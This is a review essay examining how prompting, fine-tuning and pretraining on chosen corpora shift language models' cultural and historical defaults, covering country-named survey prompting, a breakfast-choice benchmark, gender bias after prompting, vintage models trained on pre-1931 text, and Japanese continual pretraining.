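Prompting can still have a large effect when the aim is to bring out old patterns rather than shut out new ones. In *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, Levchenko used a small base model with 1.5 billion weights to measure the perplexity of 732 sentences from Italian books of 1610 to 1689. On average, the old sentences were 2.4 times as surprising to the model as modern versions. A one-line introduction saying that the text was seventeenth-century Italian cut their perplexity by 58% on average, and by 43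 to 66% depending on the book. For eighteenth-century Russian sentences, which differed from modern Russian mainly in spelling, the reduction was 17%.

This is what the Bayesian account predicts, since the line makes a seventeenth-century writer more probable, and so makes words like *etiandio* more probable too. A second finding is also consistent with this account. Levchenko replaced the long "s" with the modern letter in the most difficult book and left the old vocabulary and grammar alone. The text became more surprising, perhaps because the long "s" had been one of the clues to the period.

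The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Any introduction gives a model some context for a short, isolated sentence. Levchenko didn't compare the line with one of equal length that named the wrong century or no century, so part of the 58% may come from the word "Italian".

The experiment also didn't ask the model to reason about anything that happened after 1689. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model trained on text up to 1875, argues that a prompted modern model can imitate a Victorian's style but can't set aside what it learned from later text. Imitating the style may be enough for a novelist who needs a convincing letter from 1860. But a historian who asks the same model how likely an American civil war seemed that year faces the same problem as the political scientist, because the model has already learned that the war happened.

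## Experiments that ask a model to answer from another culture

Naming a country in the prompt can bring out patterns from that country that a model has already learned, just as a one-line introduction helped Levchenko's model predict seventeenth-century Italian. Surveys show that naming a country often works.

### Naming a country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested cultural prompting for 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models. The models answered ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. People's answers to the same questions determine their country's position on the map of values that Nguyen and Ahmad also used, so the researchers could place each model on that map too.

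Each model first answered as "an average human being", and then, for each country, as an average human being born and living there. The researchers averaged over ten wordings of the prompt (only one for GPT-3) and measured the distance on the map between the model's answers and those of the country's people.

| Model | Average distance, no country → country named | Countries where the distance fell |
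|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 → 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 → 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 → 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 → 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 → 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country cut the average distance by 35 to 39% for the three newest models. GPT-4o's average distance was still 1.57, about the same as between its default answers and those of people in Uruguay. The percentage of countries that improved is a poor guide to how much they improved, since GPT-3 improved for 80% of countries but by only 12% on average.

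The effect of prompting also varied widely between countries, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, an almost complete correction. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. When the default is already close to a country, prompting can't reduce the distance much but can increase it a lot. But the distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default wasn't close to it.

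The Finnish result is odd because GPT-4o's answers resembled those of Finns until it was told to answer as one. On the Bayesian account, the word "Finland" may raise the probability of text about Finns, much of it written by outsiders, rather than text by Finns. That would fit the result, but Tao and colleagues didn't test it.

The two axes of their measure capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, and a change of tone moved one of Nguyen and Ahmad's models a long way on this map. Such noise is unlikely to explain the overall improvement, because that is averaged over ten wordings and more than a hundred countries, but it could explain some of the results for single countries.

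In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims*, Asseri, Abdelaziz and Al-Wabil (2025) report Tao and colleagues' results differently. They write that cultural prompting reduced bias by 81 to 92% for Western European and East Asian cultures, but by only 58 to 67% for the Middle East and North Africa. These figures do not appear in the main text of the original paper, whose examples show the opposite pattern, with a very large gain for Jordan and losses for Finland, Switzerland and Taiwan. The review also lists Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models tested, although all five came from OpenAI. The review's abstract describes a "71-81% improvement in cultural alignment", which confuses the share of countries that improved with the amount of improvement.

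### Letting software write the prompt

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights. Their handwritten prompt added a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before each question. They then used DSPy, a tool that searches for better prompts automatically. A language model generates new instructions, and the software measures how close each one brings the answers to the survey results and keeps the best one.

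To check that the winning instruction worked in general, they tuned it on 80% of the countries, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this until every country had been in a test group. These are the average distances, with the results of the best search method in the last column:

| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Automatically tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
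| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten sentence helped every model, and tuning the prompt helped four of the five further. Llama 4 had looked hard to steer with the handwritten prompt but came closest with the tuned one, so a weak result from one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks the pattern. Tuning needed a capable model to propose the instructions, though. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model proposed them, the tuned prompts were mostly no better than the handwritten sentence, except for Llama 4.

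Tuning could put the right answers into the prompt, as choosing among fifty wordings did with the mayor's name. Testing on separate countries largely rules this out, because an instruction tuned without Jordan's survey results can't contain them. It could still contain a general correction that the tuning software derived from neighboring countries' results, such as a warning against overly liberal answers. That would add a small but useful amount of evidence to the prompt.

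The gains were again largest for countries far from the Western default. The tuned prompt moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. These figures include countries used for tuning, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of how well the prompt works on a new country.

### Newer models and the trouble with France

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It has 24 questions, mostly about work and everyday life, and gives each country a score on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model filled it in 50 times with no country specified and 50 times for each of six countries.

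By default, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming a country reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven of the eight models. It fell by 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the best performers, from 1,037 to 792 points. The total rose only for Llama 3.1, by 27%.

Across all eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as someone from France, all eight models gave answers closer to Americans' than to French people's. Together with the results for Finland and Switzerland, this suggests that models don't distinguish well between rich Western countries and give something like a generic Western answer for all of them. The evidence is limited because Luther and Brown tested only one country in continental Europe.

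Llama 3.1 was the only model that got worse here, but the closely related Llama 3.3 did best with the handwritten prompt in Eren and colleagues' test. A family of models can therefore appear to respond well to cultural prompting on one questionnaire and poorly on another.

### Asking in another language

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to get a Russian perspective from an Anthropic model, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. They either added "How would someone from Russia respond to this question?" in English, or translated the question into Russian without asking for a Russian perspective. They did the same for China and Turkey, and had native speakers check the translations.

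When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country. When the researchers only translated the question, the answers stayed closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries. For example, the researchers asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When they asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose yes, as 57% of Turks do. When they asked in Turkish instead, it chose no and argued for freedom of expression.

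This can be consistent with the Bayesian account. A question in Turkish is strong evidence that a Turkish speaker wrote it, but it doesn't settle whose opinion the answer should give. Post-training teaches an assistant to reply as itself, so it may correctly infer that the user is Turkish and still give its usual opinion. The English prompt removes this ambiguity by asking for someone else's answer.

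The language of a question can still affect the answers of newer models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports tests comparing models' answers with those of people in the United States and China. When asked in Chinese, GPT-4.1 gave answers close to those of Chinese people, while GPT-4o's answers were still closer to those of Americans. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by 18.7% in English but by only 4.9% in Chinese. Perhaps asking in Chinese had already reduced that distance, or the models follow instructions less well in Chinese.

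Language also affected advice in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health. When a friend's symptoms were described in English, models rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist than when the same information was in Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people. The effect of naming a culture depended on the model.

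A bilingual user might therefore get different advice in each language without having asked for a cultural perspective. Naming the perspective she wants has a much more predictable effect than switching languages.

### Choosing a local breakfast

Many cultural defaults concern ordinary things like breakfast rather than the opinions that surveys ask for. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tests these defaults with 304 questions about food, family and leisure in 12 cultures. Each question has four answers, each from a different culture. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The model doesn't see which culture an option comes from, and no option counts as correct.

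The researchers gave each model four versions of the prompt:

- *No context*: only the question and the options.
- *Location*: a line giving the user's location, such as West Java.
- *Location and wish*: the same line, and a statement that the user wants a familiar choice that suits the place.
- *Facts*: no location or wish, but a sentence about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java.

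They also rotated the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a particular answer letter. Without context, British and American options together made up 35% of the choices after adjusting for how often each culture appeared, compared with 17% under an even split. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options made up 3% each.

With a location, the researchers counted how often the model chose the option from that place, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. They also measured the gap between four well-represented cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, China and South Korea) and three poorly represented ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam, in India):

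| Model | Local choice, location only | Local choice, location and wish | Published gap, no context → location and wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% | 66% | 0.122 → 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 66% | 0.122 → 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 64% | 0.110 → 0.180 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49% | 58% | 0.111 → 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 47% | 56% | 0.104 → 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43% | 50% | 0.097 → 0.151 |

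In all six models, prompting made local choices much more common than chance, but the published gap widened. Arora and colleagues conclude that cultural prompting mainly benefits cultures that are already well represented, and that prompts alone can't resolve the bias.

### Did the gap really widen?

The two gaps in the last column appear to be on different scales. The gap without context compares each culture's share of all choices, which would average 8.3% across 12 cultures. Each question offers only four of them, so the average culture is chosen in 25% of the questions where it appears, three times its share of all choices. The United Kingdom's 18.2% share means that models chose the British option about 55% of the time when it was available, compared with about 9% for Northern Nigeria.

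The gap after prompting must instead be in how often models chose the local option. If it were also a gap in shares, then given the rates the paper reports for the other three, the well-represented cultures would have needed more choices than there were.

Multiplying the default shares by three puts both results on roughly the same scale:

| | Four well-represented cultures | Three poorly represented cultures | Gap |
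|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 41% | 11% | 30 points |
| Location and wish | about 65% | 48% | about 17 points |

On this scale, the gap shrank by almost half. The poorly represented cultures gained about 37 points and the well-represented ones about 24. In both groups, the prompt eliminated around 40% of the cases in which the model had not chosen the local option. These figures are averages over the six models and are approximate because some cultures appeared more often than others.

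The same mismatch affects the paper's measure of how much a location helps, which subtracts a culture's default share from its rate of local choices. By that measure, the location added 44 to 58 points for the United Kingdom and 25 to 37 for Northern Nigeria. Subtracting the default rate of choice instead would leave roughly 10 to 20 points for the United Kingdom and 20 to 30 for Northern Nigeria. Even the published figures don't support the paper's claim that the location had a "near-zero" effect on underrepresented cultures.

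Even with the strongest prompt, models passed over the local option 59% of the time for users in Northern Nigeria, 52% for Ethiopia and 45% for Assam. Scarce training text would explain this, but Arora and colleagues trained no models on different text, so they couldn't test that explanation. Their recommendation to change the training data may be right, but it doesn't follow from the experiment.

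The test also counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. Choosing eggs for a user in West Java is a failure, though plenty of people there eat them. The test also treats West Java and Indonesia as separate cultures, though West Java is part of Indonesia. If a question offers an option from each, a model that picks the Indonesian one for a user in West Java fails.

Most of the models were small, and all had to answer with only a single letter. The two that made the most local choices, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, were among the largest. A leading assistant that can reason before it answers might do considerably better, but nobody in these studies tested one on this task.

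### Facts with nowhere to apply them

Adding the four facts barely changed the models' choices. The difference from the default was below 0.02 for every model, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the default is too entrenched for facts in a prompt to shift.

But the prompt with the facts named no location. A model told that Americans eat eggs for breakfast and people in West Java eat porridge must still answer what "people" usually eat, without being told which people are meant. The facts give it no reason to change its answer, even if it interprets them correctly. Spreading answers evenly across cultures, once the prompt includes a fact about each, is a reasonable standard for fairness, but failing to meet it isn't the same as resisting evidence.

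The researchers could have tested for resistance by supplying the facts together with the location. If the prompt includes the user's location in West Java and the fact that porridge is a common breakfast there, and the model still picks eggs, it has failed to use relevant evidence. The experiment had no such condition, so it doesn't show whether evidence can correct a cultural default when an instruction can't. A company adapting an assistant to Northern Nigeria could well supply both the user's location and a retrieved page about local food.

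### The same pattern at a smaller size

A default can also keep its pattern while becoming weaker. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias after Prompting*, mainly for gender and occupation. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the cleaner because she was late". For each occupation, they measured bias as how much more often the model links it to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. They did this once using the model's probabilities for the next words, and again after putting the sentence into a multiple-choice prompt.

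The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models tested. On other questions, the correlation was at least 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The researchers conclude that bias carries over into prompted tasks and that developers need to make the underlying models fairer.

However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22% to 10% under the multiple-choice prompt. Falcon 40B's average bias fell only from 29% to 28%.

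Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 28%. Telling the model to avoid bias lowered the average only to 26%, and asking it to review its own answer raised the average slightly. A method that first replaces details with neutral placeholders, then asks again with the original words, lowered it to 6%.

Stating a reversed stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, lowered the bias to 9% and turned the correlation negative, which means the model tended to err in the opposite direction. None of these methods worked reliably in every model. With Falcon 40B, for instance, the correlation stayed at 0.87 even after a reversed stereotype. A company would therefore have to test a corrective prompt on the model it uses and check for overcorrection.

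### An average person and a whole population

Overcorrection is a particular risk when a prompt names a group. In the invented corpus, idli appears in half of the minority's breakfast scenes, so a model that includes idli in every such scene is as far from the corpus rate as one that never includes it.

Most of the tests above can't detect this. Tao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer and compared it with a country's average. The breakfast test even rewards uniformity, since a model would have to answer "porridge" for everyone in West Java to get a perfect score.

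Durmus and colleagues compared the full spread of answers and found a clear case of overcorrection. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. With that prompt, it answered "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, although 42% of Russians choose that answer. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

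*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. The researchers told the models to answer open questions from the perspective of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. People from each group answered the same questions, and so did people outside the group who imagined belonging to it.

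The models' answers were often more like those of the outsiders than those of members of the group. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When the question was what life is like for the group, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for White people. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, where a person's group made little difference to the answer.

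Names worked better than labels for some groups. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for White men and women. The advantage of names fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about the writer, because people's names often appear beside text they wrote, while a label like "Black man" often appears in text by someone else.

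The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, such as how hard life in the group seems. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only about three of the five. Raising the temperature setting, which makes answers more random, didn't solve this because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

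Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the way pretraining rewards likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. Their explanation is incomplete, because a model that matched its corpus would still give a 10% probability to a view that 10% of a group's writers hold. Post-training is a more likely cause of at least part of the flattening, since the post-trained model in Santurkar and colleagues' tests gave far more uniform answers than the base model. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two causes, because all four models had gone through some post-training. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may differ.

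How much the flattening matters depends on the use. A novelist who needs one believable breakfast in Chennai can accept a typical one, but a researcher who wants a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents needs their disagreements as well as the average. Genewein and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that it is hard to produce such a mixture of views with a single prompt.

She could use many different prompts instead. Wang and colleagues tried this for tasks where the aim is to collect varied responses, such as imagining what could go wrong with a new app. In three of the four models, descriptions of random individuals, with details like a cat named George and a favorite meal, produced the most varied answers, more varied than those from prompts naming a race or gender. To imitate a real population, though, the researcher would need a census or survey to decide how many of her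 invented people are religious, rural or poor. The mix would then come from her evidence, not from the model's information about the country.

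## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test how training text affects a model's behavior by changing the text. They either train a new model from scratch on a chosen corpus or train a finished model further. Both methods change the model's weights, which prompting does not, so the results also show how much a user loses by relying on prompts.

### Three ways to write like 1914

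Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining on one task. They took passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and had three models continue them:

- *Prompting*: GPT-4o got the book's date, an instruction to keep to its style, and either one example of period prose or twenty.
- *Fine-tuning*: GPT-4o mini got extra training on about 2,000 passages from other books of the same decade, each with its real continuation.
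- *Pretraining*: GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million weights, had learned only from books published between 1880 and 1914.

People are bad at dating short passages, so the researchers trained software to do it, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then compared the estimated dates of each model's continuations with those of real period prose. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

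JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and D(P ‖ M) is the extra loss from using M to predict data drawn from P.

| Model | Divergence from real prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |

The software most often dated GPT-4o's writing to the twenty-first century, and twenty examples worked no better than one. This fits poorly with the Bayesian account, under which more examples should make a writer of 1913 more probable. A single line about the period had helped Levchenko's model a great deal, but that was a base model predicting old sentences, whereas GPT-4o is a post-trained assistant writing new ones. Post-training may have given GPT-4o a style that examples barely change.

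The fine-tuned model and GPT-1914 both came very close to real prose, but the dating software probably relies on coarse features of style, so it could easily miss a modern idea in old-fashioned wording. For a harder test, the researchers picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another, from 1913, described an imaginary sunrise on the moon as colorful, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not seen.

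Experts then saw four answers to a question and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%. Fine-tuning produced much better imitations than prompting, though experts could still often tell them from real passages. Up to a fifth of some models' answers contained a disclaimer that a writer in 1914 would not have needed, such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914".

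Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period text. Their evidence is indirect. GPT-1914 took no part in the test with experts, and its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning fell short in the experiment, but that does not show that pretraining would have done better.

### Newer models follow the date

The finding that prompted models sound too modern is already out of date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each prompt describes a context, such as an American engineer writing about coastal guns in 1861, and the model has to answer as a writer in that position would. Software again estimated the answers' dates from their style, and Claude models judged their content by comparing them with real passages and wrong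 ones.

| Model | Style too modern by | Writing new passages | Filling gaps in a text | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 years | 26 | 35 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 years | 44 | 66 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 3 years | 54 | 39 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 years | 71 | 93 | 96 |

The last three columns are scores out of 100, but a real passage would average only about 90 for writing. With only a prompt, GPT-6 Astra matched the period about as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and scored far higher on all three. One model's failure to follow a prompt is therefore weak evidence about what prompting can do in general.

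Fine-tuning still did better on one other measure. Software trained to tell real period prose from language models' imitations gave the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 88 points out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra only 24. The researchers advise against relying heavily on this score because fine-tuning seems to raise it easily.

The description of the context matters. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 got the wrong ones, its writing score fell from 68 to 54.

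Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples had the side effect of lowering its score for filling gaps from 66 to 39. When prompted instead, the best models exaggerate whatever differs from the present, using too many "thees" and "thous" and portraying women as too pious.

Sixty-two of the questions are about things nobody could have known at the time. For example, one asks what a 1924 radio handbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s, and the right answer is "insufficient information". These questions count towards the knowledge score, so even if GPT-6 Astra lost all its missing points on them, it must have got at least about 85% of them right. But a model can get this question right by using later information about when the antenna appeared. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can make a forecast uninfluenced by later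 facts, which is what the political scientist needs.

### Later knowledge survives fine-tuning

If fine-tuning replaced a model's later knowledge along with its style, she could fine-tune a current model on older text and ask it about the Eastmere election. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They divided English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million tokens for each. For every period, they trained a small model from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which had already learned from modern text.

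They then gave the models sentences with a word missing. The Oxford English Dictionary gives the year when each missing word was first recorded with the meaning it has in the sentence. In one sentence, a driver is tired of the police towing a car to a car ___. The answer is "pound", in a sense first recorded in 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model trained from scratch on the same text didn't rank it in the top 100.

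A model can give a right answer without having seen later text. The model trained from scratch ranked "silver" about twelfth in a sentence about winning three golds and a ___, although that use of the word dates from 1960. It could have guessed from "gold". To allow for such guesses, the researchers divided each model's success on later meanings by its success on earlier ones. Even after this adjustment, the fine-tuned models did suspiciously well on later meanings.

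The models trained from scratch were less fluent, scoring 70 to 74% on a grammar test against 81 to 84% for the fine-tuned ones. They were also less than a twentieth of Llama's size, so the two sets differed in more than their training text. Fine-tuning on far more than 10 million tokens might erase more of what a model learned earlier, but this experiment gives no reason to rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

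Training from scratch on text up to a chosen date produces the model that Lopez-Lira and colleagues called θₜ, whose answers a prompted cutoff is supposed to imitate. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists other such models, including TiMaGPT, twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The largest models in these yearly families have about four billion weights, so if one of them forecasts an election badly, the reason may be that it doesn't know the result or that it isn't very capable.

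### A model that stops in 1930

The best-known vintage model, meaning one trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, is talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that they trained the model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web text from FineWeb, so any difference in behavior between the two probably comes from the training text.

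On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing the questions that make no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

On questions about the past, talkie did better. Underwood and colleagues compared the base versions of the twins by measuring which of several answers each model found most probable:

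| Percentage correct | talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a text | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Passages for a given context | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation between corpora and opinions, because the researchers changed the corpus and kept the design the same. Still, the twins' corpora differ in more than date, since one contains scanned printed works and the other contains web pages. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a vintage model in its cutoff alone.

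Style explains a good part of such differences. The same test included Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern model that Underwood and colleagues had trained further on just 119 old books. Its score for filling gaps rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly as high as talkie's, while its score for knowledge fell slightly. Before this training, the model may already have had enough knowledge to rule out many wrong answers but assigned higher probabilities to the modern-sounding ones.

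*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for TypewriterLM, a vintage model with seven billion weights. On questions about everyday situations such as cooking and fishing, it chose the right continuation 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the modern Qwen3 4B. When the researchers had Claude rewrite a set of these questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40% and Qwen's fell to 54%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 14. A test written in one group's language can make a model trained on another group's language look less able than it is.

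### Python from a model without computers

Researchers can also use vintage models to test whether a prompt can teach a skill that the training text could hardly have contained. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python and asked for new ones. The models solved a few of the problems when given a hundred attempts at each. Each correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

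Petrov and colleagues found that a small transformer can't learn a wholly new skill from a prefix. The Python result supports the view that a larger model can do a new task by combining old skills, in this case copying a pattern and reversing an operation. This ability is limited, since the web-trained models did far better. The examples in the prompt also gave the model information about Python that a reader in 1930 could not have got from an instruction alone.

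### How the present gets back in

Keeping later text out of a corpus is hard. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to Levine and colleagues, later facts can enter through misdated documents, or through old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series. The library catalog gave the year a series began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter.

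Leaks seem to be rare, though the test for them could miss many. Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about historical events and counted an answer as fully correct if it gave the right year and added real information. The post-trained talkie gave no fully correct answers about events after 1930 and showed some knowledge of only 0.9% of them. But it gave fully correct answers for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Since the models recall so little of their training text, they would also reveal little of what leaked in.

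Post-training introduces modern influence more subtly. No sample chatbot conversations existed in 1930, so to avoid using modern ones, talkie's developers began with question-and-answer pairs taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. During this training, the smaller version started answering in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites.

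Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting a sample answer only if all its words, apart from common ones such as "the" and "this", came from a single old document. But they used Claude to write the first 1,000 instructions and a language model to select the best examples. The selection can therefore reflect the bias of a 2026 model even when every word in an answer dates from 1890.

In April, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger version of talkie by the summer of 2026. The researchers who tested talkie in September still used the one with 13 billion weights.

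### Surviving books and past people

Even a perfectly clean corpus from 1913 would be biased by who wrote it. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 paper by Thierry Poibeau, argues that historical language models reproduce the structure of surviving archives, not the minds of past people. What survives depends on who could write, which kinds of text they wrote, and what later generations kept. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, public discourse and populations. A claim about a population needs much more support than one about the texts.

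Choosing an earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM replaced the bias of the modern web with the bias of a university library. About 98% of its corpus comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, and Luo and colleagues describe the corpus as centered on the United States and Britain. If the model disapproves of women working in factories, that is some evidence of what such books contained, but very poor evidence of what factory workers thought.

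Vintage models still have uses despite this objection. Yakura and colleagues used talkie to study people living now. They had 240 participants chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral judgments. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. The researchers write that this finding doesn't establish what anyone believed in 1930.

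Vintage models in other languages, such as the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* and the Classical Chinese model of *Lüshi-1840* (2026), are trained on other archives. They too can learn only from people whose writing has survived.

### Training a model on more Japanese

Today, people who want a model to know more about their own country usually continue pretraining a finished model on text in their language, which is called continual pretraining. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) examined how well this works for Japanese.

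They first estimated how much of each language a model had learned from. They had each model write 100,000 texts without any prompt, then used software to identify the languages:

| Source | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 0.4% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese developer) | 63.4% | 36.4% |

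For Llama 2, whose developer published the real shares, the estimates put the languages in nearly the right order. This is weak evidence that the exact percentages are right, so Llama 3.1's 92% is only a rough figure. But the gap between it and the web's 43% is too large to dismiss, and suggests that developers of open models were still making their corpora much more English than the web.

Takase and Honda then looked at four models that other groups had made by continual pretraining. Averaging the three tests of Japanese cultural knowledge they used gives these results:

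| Model and starting point | Japanese tokens added | Cultural knowledge | Maths problems in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow, from Llama 3.1 8B | 210 billion | 43 → 70 | 53 → 60 |
| ABEJA, from Qwen2.5 32B | 70 billion | 54 → 68 | 76 → 33 |
| ELYZA, from Qwen2.5 32B | 20 billion | 54 → 62 | 76 → 69 |
| Bakeneko, from Qwen2.5 32B | 18 billion | 56 → 56 | 82 → 84 |

The three models with the most added Japanese text learned a good deal about Japan. ABEJA's maths score collapsed, but the model could still calculate. It solved 83% of the same Japanese problems when the prompt included worked examples with English solutions. The extra training had damaged its ability to reason in Japanese, or at least to do so in the test's format, and a different prompt got around the damage.

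### What a gain in knowledge costs

Across models, Takase and Honda found that cultural knowledge rises with the logarithm of the training spent on Japanese:

score ≈ a + b log(number of weights × Japanese tokens)

Each doubling of that training adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much training as the one before. This held both for models trained from scratch and for continual pretraining. The researchers conclude that continual pretraining has no cost advantage, because how much a model learns about Japan depends on how much it is trained on Japanese.

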